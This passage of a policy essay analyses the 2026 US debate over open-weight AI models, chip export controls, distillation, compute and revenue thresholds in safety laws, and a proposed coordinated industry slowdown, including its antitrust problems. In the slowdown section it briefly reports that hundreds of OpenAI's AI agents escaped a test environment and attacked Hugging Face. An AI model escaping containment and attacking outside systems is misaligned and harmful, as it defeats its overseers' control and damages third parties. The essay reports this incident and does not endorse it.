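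OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the open letter over the weekend. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 signatories by August 2. Some were customers with an interest in cheap models, such as DoorDash, which runs some internal tasks on Kimi. Fortune (2026) asked whether the big companies' support was genuine.

OpenAI's signature on the letter is not strong evidence that it was, because OpenAI could sign without giving up anything it had asked for. The letter does not commit any company to publishing weights, and it leaves room for action against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models." Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Google still depended on selling closed models.

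Anthropic still refused to sign. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks remarked that the whole technology industry except Anthropic had come out in favor of open source. The refusal was bad publicity, and a company that wanted only to hide a commercial motive would have found it easier to sign. But refusing also left Anthropic free to lobby for rules that could hurt open developers, so the refusal is weak evidence about its motive.

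### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered on July 27 in a post published by Anthropic, writing that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and calling models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also concluded that Anthropic had not called for a ban. Amodei admitted that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition. He said this had never been his goal, and that such a ban would not stop terrorists, who probably would not be operating as legitimate American businesses.

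His greatest fear in the post is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks open weights make no difference to this danger, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. His second fear, which open weights do affect, is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious flaws. He therefore ranks a version of the race framing above the weapons framing.

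He also disputed two of the letter's claims: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that wide access necessarily favors defenders. He argued that a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while the defense would take years. He wanted tests to settle such questions and proposed three measures.

### Limits on chips

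The first is to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling. Amodei argues that China makes too few chips of its own to overtake the United States. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), agrees that Chinese industry still struggles to supply enough computing power for training. But Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems that use its chips, and Triolo thinks 2027 will be the critical year for them.

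Chip companies would bear much of the cost. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026, and that ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. Chinese developers would lose computing power, and American firms that use their models would get fewer or later improvements. Anthropic and OpenAI would benefit because their cheapest competitors would slow down.

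This measure addresses Amodei's first fear, if he is right about China's dependence on foreign chips. It does much less about terrorists, who could still download existing Chinese models even if a chip shortage delayed the next one. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

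The dates also weaken the charge that warnings about AI weapons produced this policy. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT and Amodei testified to the Senate. Anthropic may have helped keep or tighten the controls, but it did not create them.

### Action against distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, records the answers and sometimes the reasoning, and trains its own model to reproduce them. This takes much less computing power than developing the same skills from scratch. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it, and he wants policies to deter industrial-scale distillation.

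In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorized distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI linked part of a similar effort to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's improvement and credits changes in the model's design. The House committees side with the American companies and cite federal investigations that found proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. However, the committees also consulted frontier developers, who have the best records of what happened on their own systems and a commercial interest in how Congress interprets those records.

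Some distillation is ordinary practice. The open letter's signatories distinguish the "widely used technique" from misappropriation and ask for targeted legal remedies, and Amodei, despite the public quarrel, says he wants the same. But it will be hard to separate legitimate distillation from misappropriation. Defenders of open models told Axios that if the government treats distillation as theft, it may end up restricting models whose developers never copied anyone. A small American developer accused of copying would have to prove where its training data came from, and would be less able than a large one to afford the lawyers.

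This measure protects Anthropic's business the most directly of the three. The company would want to stop rivals from copying Claude even if no model could help anyone build a weapon. The security case is still reasonable, since distillation might pass on a dangerous skill without the original model's safeguards. But Amodei mainly objects that distillation lets China get around the chip controls, which is an argument about the AI race with China.

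Anthropic can also prevent some extraction of Claude's reasoning without government action. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes new restrictions that stop users from editing a conversation's history for this purpose. The restrictions also affect honest customers who edited histories for other reasons. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such defenses would first affect the smaller updates that Chinese developers release between major models.

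### Safety tests for every capable model

Amodei's third measure would require testing models before release for cyber risks, biological risks and the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend (alignment risk). It would cover all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The industry proposals he praises would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. This measure addresses the weapons risk most directly and raises the hardest question about fairness.

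A safety test that applies to all developers can force only the open-weight ones to change their business. Suppose two developers finish equally capable models, either of which could guide an amateur through growing a dangerous virus. The closed developer adds a filter, shows the testers that it blocks such requests, and passes. The open developer can add the same filter, but users will remove it, so the developer has to remove the dangerous ability from the model itself, keep the weights private, or abandon the release.

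In this example, the result is unequal because the public is safer with the filtered model. A test that ignored this difference would not measure what it was meant to measure. A rule that makes dangerous products more expensive is not protectionist just because some companies specialize in those products.

The result would be harder to defend if the testers trusted closed models' safeguards too easily. Amazon's researchers got around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and a thief who stole a closed model's weights could remove all of its safeguards. A fair test would attack the closed model as it is sold and the open model after further training, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It would hold both to the same limit on how much they could help an attacker. It would also have to consider what attackers can already download, because blocking an American open model would achieve little if an equally dangerous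 Chinese one were freely available. An agency that instead presumed all open weights to be dangerous would be protecting closed developers, even if it didn't intend to.

Evaluators can test an open model before its weights are released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's promised release of the weights. The two institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and that it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts. They could run only a selection of hacking tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and had no power to delay the release. Tests that involve retraining a model, as OpenAI's did, would take more time and money.

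The biggest problem with the proposal is probably that it would not bind foreign developers. An American law could stop Meta or Nvidia from publishing a dangerous model, but not Moonshot from publishing one in Beijing. American open developers would bear the burden of testing, while foreign developers could still release dangerous models. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China, and thinks limited cooperation may be possible because China also has reason to fear biological attacks. Until there is an international agreement, domestic testing would only partly reduce the risk, though it could still be worthwhile because American models can be dangerous too.

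### What Nvidia and Meta want

Free models encourage more people to buy or rent Nvidia's chips. Huang's claim that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity" therefore serves his company's business, just as Amodei's safety warnings serve his. Nvidia has also opposed chip controls. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. By May 11 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 sales to China.

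Nvidia also led the effort in 2025 to strip the annual defense bill of a measure that would have given American buyers priority in buying AI chips. Senator Jim Banks, the measure's sponsor, told Huang at a hearing on December 3, 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it. In both cases a company lobbied and then got what it wanted, which is better evidence of influence over policy than critics have offered about Anthropic and open weights.

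Meta makes its money from advertising, so it loses little by giving a model away and gains if outside developers improve it. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business and that he did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system. In July 2025, when Meta was spending heavily to catch up with the leading AI developers, he wrote that it would have to be careful about what it released openly. He gave safety as the reason, but the change also suited a company that now had more to lose by giving its best work away. Meta has since released an open model, Muse Glimmer, so a rule that made open releases harder would affect the company directly.

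These commercial interests don't settle whether open models help attackers more than defenders. The House report describes a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is evidence of misuse, but to measure the marginal risk, we would also need to know whether a closed model would have stopped the attacker and how many break-ins open models have helped prevent.

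### Restrictions since July

By early December 2026 the United States had taken limited measures, but it had not banned open weights or stopped private companies from using Chinese models.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| October | Homeland Security orders federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products | In force |
| October 22 | Treasury proposes to ban American investment in Chinese AI developers | Open for comment until December 7 |
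| November 16 | Commerce requires licenses for advanced chips bound for foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | In effect since November 19 |
| November 20 | Two House committee chairmen urge a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and sensitive infrastructure | Recommendation only |
| November | Officials discuss making companies disclose their use of Chinese models | No decision |
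| December | Congressional leaders agree to attach three bills on chip exports to the annual defense bill | Not yet law |

*Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*, from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, dates the DeepSeek order to October. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes the House recommendations. *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the Treasury's proposal would remove the current compute thresholds, so the ban would cover even developers of small models.

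The chip rule has had the clearest effect on rivals. It applies to data centers that provide Chinese companies with the computing power of about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Data centers already doing so have until February 17, 2027, to get permission. Zhipu's next major model was already late, and a source told Reuters that the rule could delay it into the first quarter of 2027 or beyond. A person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign computing power. These forecasts come from people close to the companies, but the delays are plausible, and they would affect the developers whose prices trouble Anthropic and OpenAI most.

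The rule is much harder to trace to a warning about weapons. Commerce wanted to close a gap that let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy, and the House had passed a bill on the same subject in January. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, thought the immediate cause was the controversy around Huang. In late October The New York Times had reported that American officials suspected a woman close to Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. The newspaper said she was a former executive of a data center company under investigation over chip smuggling. China rejects the report. Anthropic had lobbied for tighter chip controls and got some of what it asked for, but the government had several other reasons to act.

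American open developers have so far gained political support. The House committees complain that the United States lacks an open model that can compete with Chinese ones on price and performance, and their first set of recommendations is to build one. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If these efforts succeed, Anthropic will face more competition from American open models, although its critics accuse it of seeking less.

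China may do more than the United States to limit the release of Chinese open-weight models. On October 16 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on advanced AI. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports thresholds that include 10^26 operations of training compute, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten models. Companies must already register such exports while the ministries finish the rules, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Online services would remain exempt, so foreign customers might still be able to pay to use the strongest Chinese models but no longer be able to download them.

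## Compliance costs, size thresholds and smaller rivals

China's draft export controls use a threshold of 10^26 operations, the same figure that President Biden used in his October 2023 executive order on AI and that California and New York later wrote into law. A rule with a compute threshold applies only to models trained with more than a stated number of operations. These thresholds, together with exemptions based on revenue, determine which companies bear the costs of complying with AI regulation, including whether smaller rivals do.

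### How a fixed cost favors a large firm

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman used the phrase "raising rivals' costs" for a strategy in which a firm profits by making business more expensive for its competitors. The firm may accept higher costs itself if its rivals' costs rise more. A well-known example is *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, a 1965 Supreme Court case in which a small coal company claimed that the miners' union and the large operators had agreed on wages that small mines could not pay. The large operators relied more on machines, so high wages hurt them less.

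Safety rules can have a similar effect because much of their cost is fixed. A developer needs roughly the same lawyers, tests and reports whether its model has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose a rule costs every developer $10 million a year.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | With an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | 0 |
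| $499 million | 2.0% | 0 |
| $501 million | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Without an exemption, the smallest company in the table pays 500 times as large a share of its revenue as the biggest. The exemption removes that burden, but the heaviest remaining burden falls on companies just above the threshold. A developer whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million takes on a $10 million compliance cost to gain $2 million in sales. If it keeps half of each extra dollar as profit, its revenue has to reach about $520 million before it is better off than it was just below the threshold. It might put off growing, or sell itself to a larger company that already pays the cost.

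A successful AI company would not stay near the revenue threshold for long. By July 2025 Anthropic's annualized revenue was already about eight times the threshold, and a $10 million compliance cost would have been 0.25% of that revenue. The example also leaves out delay, which may matter more than paperwork. If a mandatory test holds up a release for two months, a startup with one product has nothing new to sell, while Google still has income from its other businesses.

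### From a license to an exemption

Sam Altman's proposal of May 2023 would have been the hardest on newcomers. He asked the Senate for an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. When senators asked where the threshold should be, he said he would prefer to define it by what a model can do, such as helping to create novel biological agents, though he thought a threshold based on computing power would be easier to measure.

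The licensing proposal connects a weapons warning to a barrier to entry more directly than any other proposal. A company that breaks a reporting rule can pay a fine and stay in business, but a company without a license can't sell its product at all. However, Altman said he wanted to leave less capable models and open-source developers alone, and Congress never created the licensing agency. Governments next adopted or debated milder measures.

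| Measure | Who it covers | Main duties | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, annual outside audit | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
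| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; the main duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with annual revenue over $500 million | Similar to SB 53, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |
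| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models; the heaviest duties normally start at 10^25 operations | Technical documentation; above the line, also risk tests, incident reports and cybersecurity | These duties began in August 2025 |

US state rules came to exempt more companies over time. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of $100 million spent on computing power, then changed it to $500 million in revenue after negotiations with the governor. In an August 2026 post on X, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had objected to SB 1047's threshold because it was too low. If the largest companies wanted these laws to burden startups, they had little success, and by Amodei's account Anthropic was arguing for more companies to be exempt.

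He also wrote that SB 53 "completely" exempts companies below its revenue threshold, which is not quite right. A small developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations still has to publish a short report about it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. These duties are light compared with writing and following a full safety framework.

A revenue exemption can also make a safety law less protective. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product. A company like this could train a very capable model and avoid SB 53's main duties because it has too little revenue. SB 1047 would have covered it because that bill's threshold took training cost into account.

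European law has no comparable revenue exemption. Its threshold of 10^25 training operations is a tenth of the American one, and the French startup Mistral has probably crossed it with its larger models. The AI Act exempts many open-weight developers from some of the paperwork, but not those whose models are classed as a systemic risk. Mistral is therefore a better example of a smaller rival facing heavy regulation than any company covered by the American state laws. But American companies' warnings about weapons were at most one of many influences on the EU's rules.

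Congress may still replace the state laws. In the summer of 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would turn much of the California and New York approach into federal law and permanently override the states. According to *AI #179 Part 2*, by the blogger thezvi, its full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenues and spending on AI. An early critic objected that the regulator could move the thresholds. That is a reasonable worry about any exemption that officials can change without a new law, but it concerns what a future regulator might do.

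### What compliance costs

A company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model has already spent far more than $10 million. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip, introduced in 2022, can perform up to about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. At 40% of that speed, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A $10 million compliance bill would add about 7% to the cost of the smallest training run that the rule covers. That is a real expense, but it would seldom keep a company out of the market. As chips get cheaper, developers with less money will cross the same threshold unless lawmakers raise it.

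The biological threshold in the 2023 order was a thousand times lower, so the same calculation gives a training cost of about $140,000, which a university laboratory could afford. EvolutionaryScale, a startup, used about 10^24 operations to train ESM3, a protein model it announced in 2024, well above the threshold. So the part of the order that most closely matched the warning about biological weapons was also the most likely to reach small developers. But EvolutionaryScale did not compete with ChatGPT or Claude, so OpenAI and Anthropic had little to gain from its paperwork. California and New York did not copy the biological threshold.

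Official estimates of the cost of AI rules are scarce and mostly concern AI other than frontier models. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that its proposed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, or about 4%. A study for the Commission put the cost of setting up a full quality-management system at €193,000 to €330,000. That would be about 19% to 33% of revenue for a company with revenue of €1 million, but negligible for Microsoft. Both estimates predate the EU's rules for general-purpose models, so they are a poor guide to a frontier developer's costs.

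SB 53 probably costs the leading companies very little, since most of them had already published safety frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A newcomer that grows past $500 million in annual revenue has to write its first one. The former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues described this situation, in which the law requires what large companies already do. The advantage is small, however, because writing and following a framework costs much less than training the model. Anthropic also had some extra work, since it wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* on the blog thezvi.

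### Evidence from European privacy law

Economists have a much better record of what happened after the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and the outside technology suppliers they used, such as advertising and analytics firms. Within a week, the websites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained market share. By the end of 2018 the overall effect had faded, although it lasted in advertising.

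Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues found a larger effect in Google's app store. They estimated that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave and the number of new apps to fall by half. Some of the apps that left probably had few users or protected personal data poorly, but the loss of new apps is harder to justify.

These results do not transfer directly to frontier AI. The privacy law applied to almost every organization that handled Europeans' personal data, including one-person businesses. SB 53's main duties apply to perhaps a dozen companies, and frontier models cost more to make than phone apps. A law that required testing for every AI product, regardless of size, would be more comparable to the privacy law.

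Rules that exempt small companies could still put them at a disadvantage. Websites seem to have dropped small suppliers partly because dealing with a well-known company felt safer. A bank choosing an AI model might similarly prefer a developer with an audited safety report, which an exempt startup would not have. In the Associated Press story carried by the Los Angeles Times, Harrison Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst who described a "moat", said that being seen as the safest bet also helps large developers with investors, chipmakers and cloud companies. If he is right, an exemption saves a startup money without giving it the same reputation.

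### Dangerous systems below the threshold

Compute thresholds spare small developers partly because they ignore what small models can do. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that American officials began by worrying about weapons and ended up regulating computing power because it was easier to measure. Researchers had found that language models improve fairly predictably with more computing power. Officials came to treat computing power as a sign of how advanced a model was, and later of how dangerous it was. The 2023 executive order justified its main threshold by the risk of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks, but a developer's duties depended on the size of the training run, not on whether the model could help with such attacks.

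Gupta and Reddie give several examples of dangerous systems that a high threshold would miss. Ukraine's military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than a single Nvidia H200 chip. *Zhousidun*, a dataset of Chinese origin, was made to train a model to find the radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Researchers have also used a drug-discovery AI system to design thousands of potentially lethal chemicals. Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that small, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

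These examples are good evidence against using computing power as the only test of danger. They are weaker evidence about biological weapons, because they concern targeting and chemistry. The 2023 order had already partly addressed the objection by setting a lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences. Gupta and Reddie do not claim that computing power is irrelevant. A general-purpose model that can guide an amateur through many steps of laboratory work poses a different danger from a small model that recognizes ships, and so far training the general-purpose kind has taken a lot of computing power.

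Gupta and Reddie also argue that because the government never defined what it meant by turning AI into a weapon, nobody who wanted to move a threshold had to show that the change was safe. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that divided countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Four months later it announced that it would withdraw the framework, citing the burden on industry and harm to diplomacy. In December the government approved Nvidia's H200 sales to China, taking a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie conclude that the debate had become a negotiation over business interests.

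That fits the chip rules well, but it does not support the usual accusation against Anthropic and OpenAI. A security rule did become a contest over industrial advantage, but the company that gained most from these two changes was Nvidia, which had called for less control and was not known for warning about weapons. Anthropic had argued for keeping chips from China.

Gupta and Reddie would have CAISI test what AI systems can do, in a secure government facility and independently of the companies. A chemistry test, for example, would check whether a model can propose a workable way to make a new toxic compound rather than whether it can answer questions about nerve agents. Anyone who wanted to deploy or export advanced capabilities would have to show that those capabilities did not materially increase the risk.

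This proposal would measure danger much better, but it might be worse for small firms. A ten-person company with a powerful chemistry model is far below every current threshold, but it would now have to pass a government test. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that central testing could become a bottleneck that favors companies with privileged access. They do not fully resolve the conflict, and perhaps nobody can, since a rule that covers small dangerous systems has to cover some small developers.

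Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, is more optimistic in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*. He argues that broad AI rules favor companies with compliance departments, and that governments should concentrate on new kinds of danger, such as AI-designed pathogens, and leave scheduling software and tutoring programs alone. This would help most startups. But his examples include supervised access to software that predicts how proteins fold or improves genetic sequences. Small biotechnology firms and university laboratories use such software every day, so a narrow security rule could cost them more than a broad one.

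### The proposal to slow down together

The dispute about smaller rivals grew much louder after September 12, 2026, when Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. His two main reasons were the growing use of AI to build better AI and an incident that July, in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He also mentioned bioterrorism as a risk, but his argument did not depend on it, so the reaction to the essay is only indirect evidence about weapons warnings.

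Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, the United States and its allies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

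David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, answered the next day in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He told the two companies to "go ahead" and slow down, arguing that they had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission. In his view, they wanted antitrust law suspended so they could "form a cartel" and friendly evaluators to police competitors who were not at the frontier.

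His main point is good. A company that believes its next model is too dangerous to finish can stop, and OpenAI did pause some of its training that summer. Amodei answers that a company that slows down alone may be overtaken by a less careful one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes a July statement by senior employees of several developers that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This pressure is a real problem, but it also means that each company is asking for protection from the others while it does what it thinks is right.

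Sacks was less accurate about competitors behind the frontier. Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at "other frontier companies", and he had written in August that his preferred rules would slow the best models but not those catching up. He also supported testing open-weight models as they come closer to the frontier. A challenger would therefore be exempt until it nearly caught up and would then face the full cost of compliance, much like the company in the table that has just passed $500 million in revenue.

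### Evaluators with desks and badges

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, was the evaluator Amodei suggested by name. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. The employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what METR publishes but can't veto its findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, so the final terms look like a concession by Anthropic.

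Six visiting evaluators are a trivial burden for Anthropic. At a laboratory with 50 employees, they would equal 12% of the staff, not counting the time spent answering their questions. A government could reduce the burden by sending fewer evaluators to smaller companies, but experienced evaluators are scarce. Andrew Strait, who recently left Britain's AI Security Institute, told the Associated Press for the same story that there are no universal standards for testing the safety of AI systems. Without them, a new company could not easily know in advance which tests it would have to pass.

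Critics doubt that METR is independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* concedes that METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but reports that part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario Amodei's sister. Because of these ties, Anthropic's competitors could reasonably object if the law appointed METR to evaluate them, but the ties do not show that METR is lenient. METR's researchers would know better than most people what to look for, and a finding that embarrasses Anthropic would be good evidence of METR's independence.

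Anthropic's published standard rules out evaluators who own part of the company or depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR's embedded team also works separately from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. The standard is harder to apply to Accenture, the consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, Anthropic is also bringing in. The American Conservative says Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. That would be well under 1% of Accenture's revenue but might matter a lot to the people doing the work.

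Anthropic currently has more control over outside criticism of its claims about pathogens than over METR's criticism of its other safety practices. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has the lowest of three tiers of access, in which evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more freedom after the review, and SecureBio has already published a trial review of an earlier report. There are also good reasons not to publish the details of a dangerous experiment.

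How evaluators are chosen is a larger problem than any one organization's ties. Anthropic and OpenAI select their own evaluators, and the worst result for smaller rivals would be a law that gave those evaluators power over every developer. In his August post, Amodei supported an idea from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a body modeled on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by fees from the firms it oversees. Such a body could at least apply the same rules to everyone, but it would be vulnerable to capture in the narrow sense if the largest developers paid for it and supplied most of its expertise.

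### The antitrust question

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less. If four car companies agreed to build fewer cars, prices would rise, and arguing that the roads would be safer would not necessarily be a valid legal defense. Acknowledging this problem in his essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the government would "mediate or at least enable" discussions between companies.

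*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, concludes that an agreement to slow development could look like a restriction of output or innovation. Existing laws that protect joint research would only partly shield the companies, so the firm suggests that they involve the government and perhaps ask Congress for specific protection.

Antitrust experts quoted in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* disagree about how serious the problem is. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies created much of it by talking about a slowdown, when they could have worked on shared safety procedures and let slower releases follow. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe eventually increases output and promotes competition. That may be true if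 the danger is real, but a court would first have to assess the danger.

Clubic also describes a European case in which carmakers worked together on cleaner engines, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and were fined about $1 billion. Shared standards can limit quality as well as guarantee it. AI companies could repeat the carmakers' mistake if they agreed on a set of tests and had no reason to go beyond them.

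On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI. They allege that the public exchange of September 12, when the other companies' leaders endorsed Amodei's essay, amounted to an illegal agreement and that customers would get less for their money. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

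That distinction comes partly from *Pennington*, the 1965 coal case, in which the Supreme Court held that companies may jointly lobby the government even if they hope to destroy their competitors. The ruling did not protect private agreements to destroy them. The AI companies can therefore lawfully ask for almost any rule, even one that would badly hurt rivals. Public posts endorsing an essay are weak evidence of a binding agreement, but private talks about pausing, which OpenAI told reporters it had held with Anthropic and Google, could matter more to a court.

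Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability for a coordinated slowdown. The administration called the request "moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), writing in the liberal Washington Monthly, called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The administration and its critics on the left seldom agree about AI, and their shared opposition made an exemption unlikely.

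In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be a "giant" in AI but did not want companies to break the rules on sharing information and working together, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

### Would a slowdown hurt the challengers?

Forming a cartel and raising rivals' costs usually have opposite effects on rivals. When the members of a cartel hold back, companies outside it usually benefit because they can take the customers that the members leave unserved. If Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down while Meta, Mistral and Moonshot carried on, the challengers would catch up. To show harm to smaller rivals, critics also need to identify a law that binds the challengers.

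Amodei wants such a law for frontier companies. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, he calls regulating all American frontier companies the most effective method because it would cover those that refuse to cooperate. His essay also says that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In August he had written that pacing "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs". The two statements are compatible if a slowdown shrinks the leaders' lead over challengers but preserves their positions relative to each other. Still, they show that he presented the idea differently to different audiences.

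Dave Karpf, a scholar of technology and politics, stresses that Anthropic was ahead when it proposed slowing the race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine and agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting the leading company decide how fast the whole industry moves. That objection would apply equally to a sincere company and a cynical one, and having a regulator with its own staff would largely resolve it.

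In a Townhall column, Erick Erickson argues that audits are fixed costs, which large companies absorb easily and startups can't, while legal liability grows with the harm a product does. On that view, a company that really cared about safety would ask to be liable for damage. He says that Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote nearly all of the column at his request. But liability works less well when the feared harm is a pandemic, because a startup that helped cause one could go bankrupt long before paying for the damage, and so would have less reason to prevent it than a company with more to lose.

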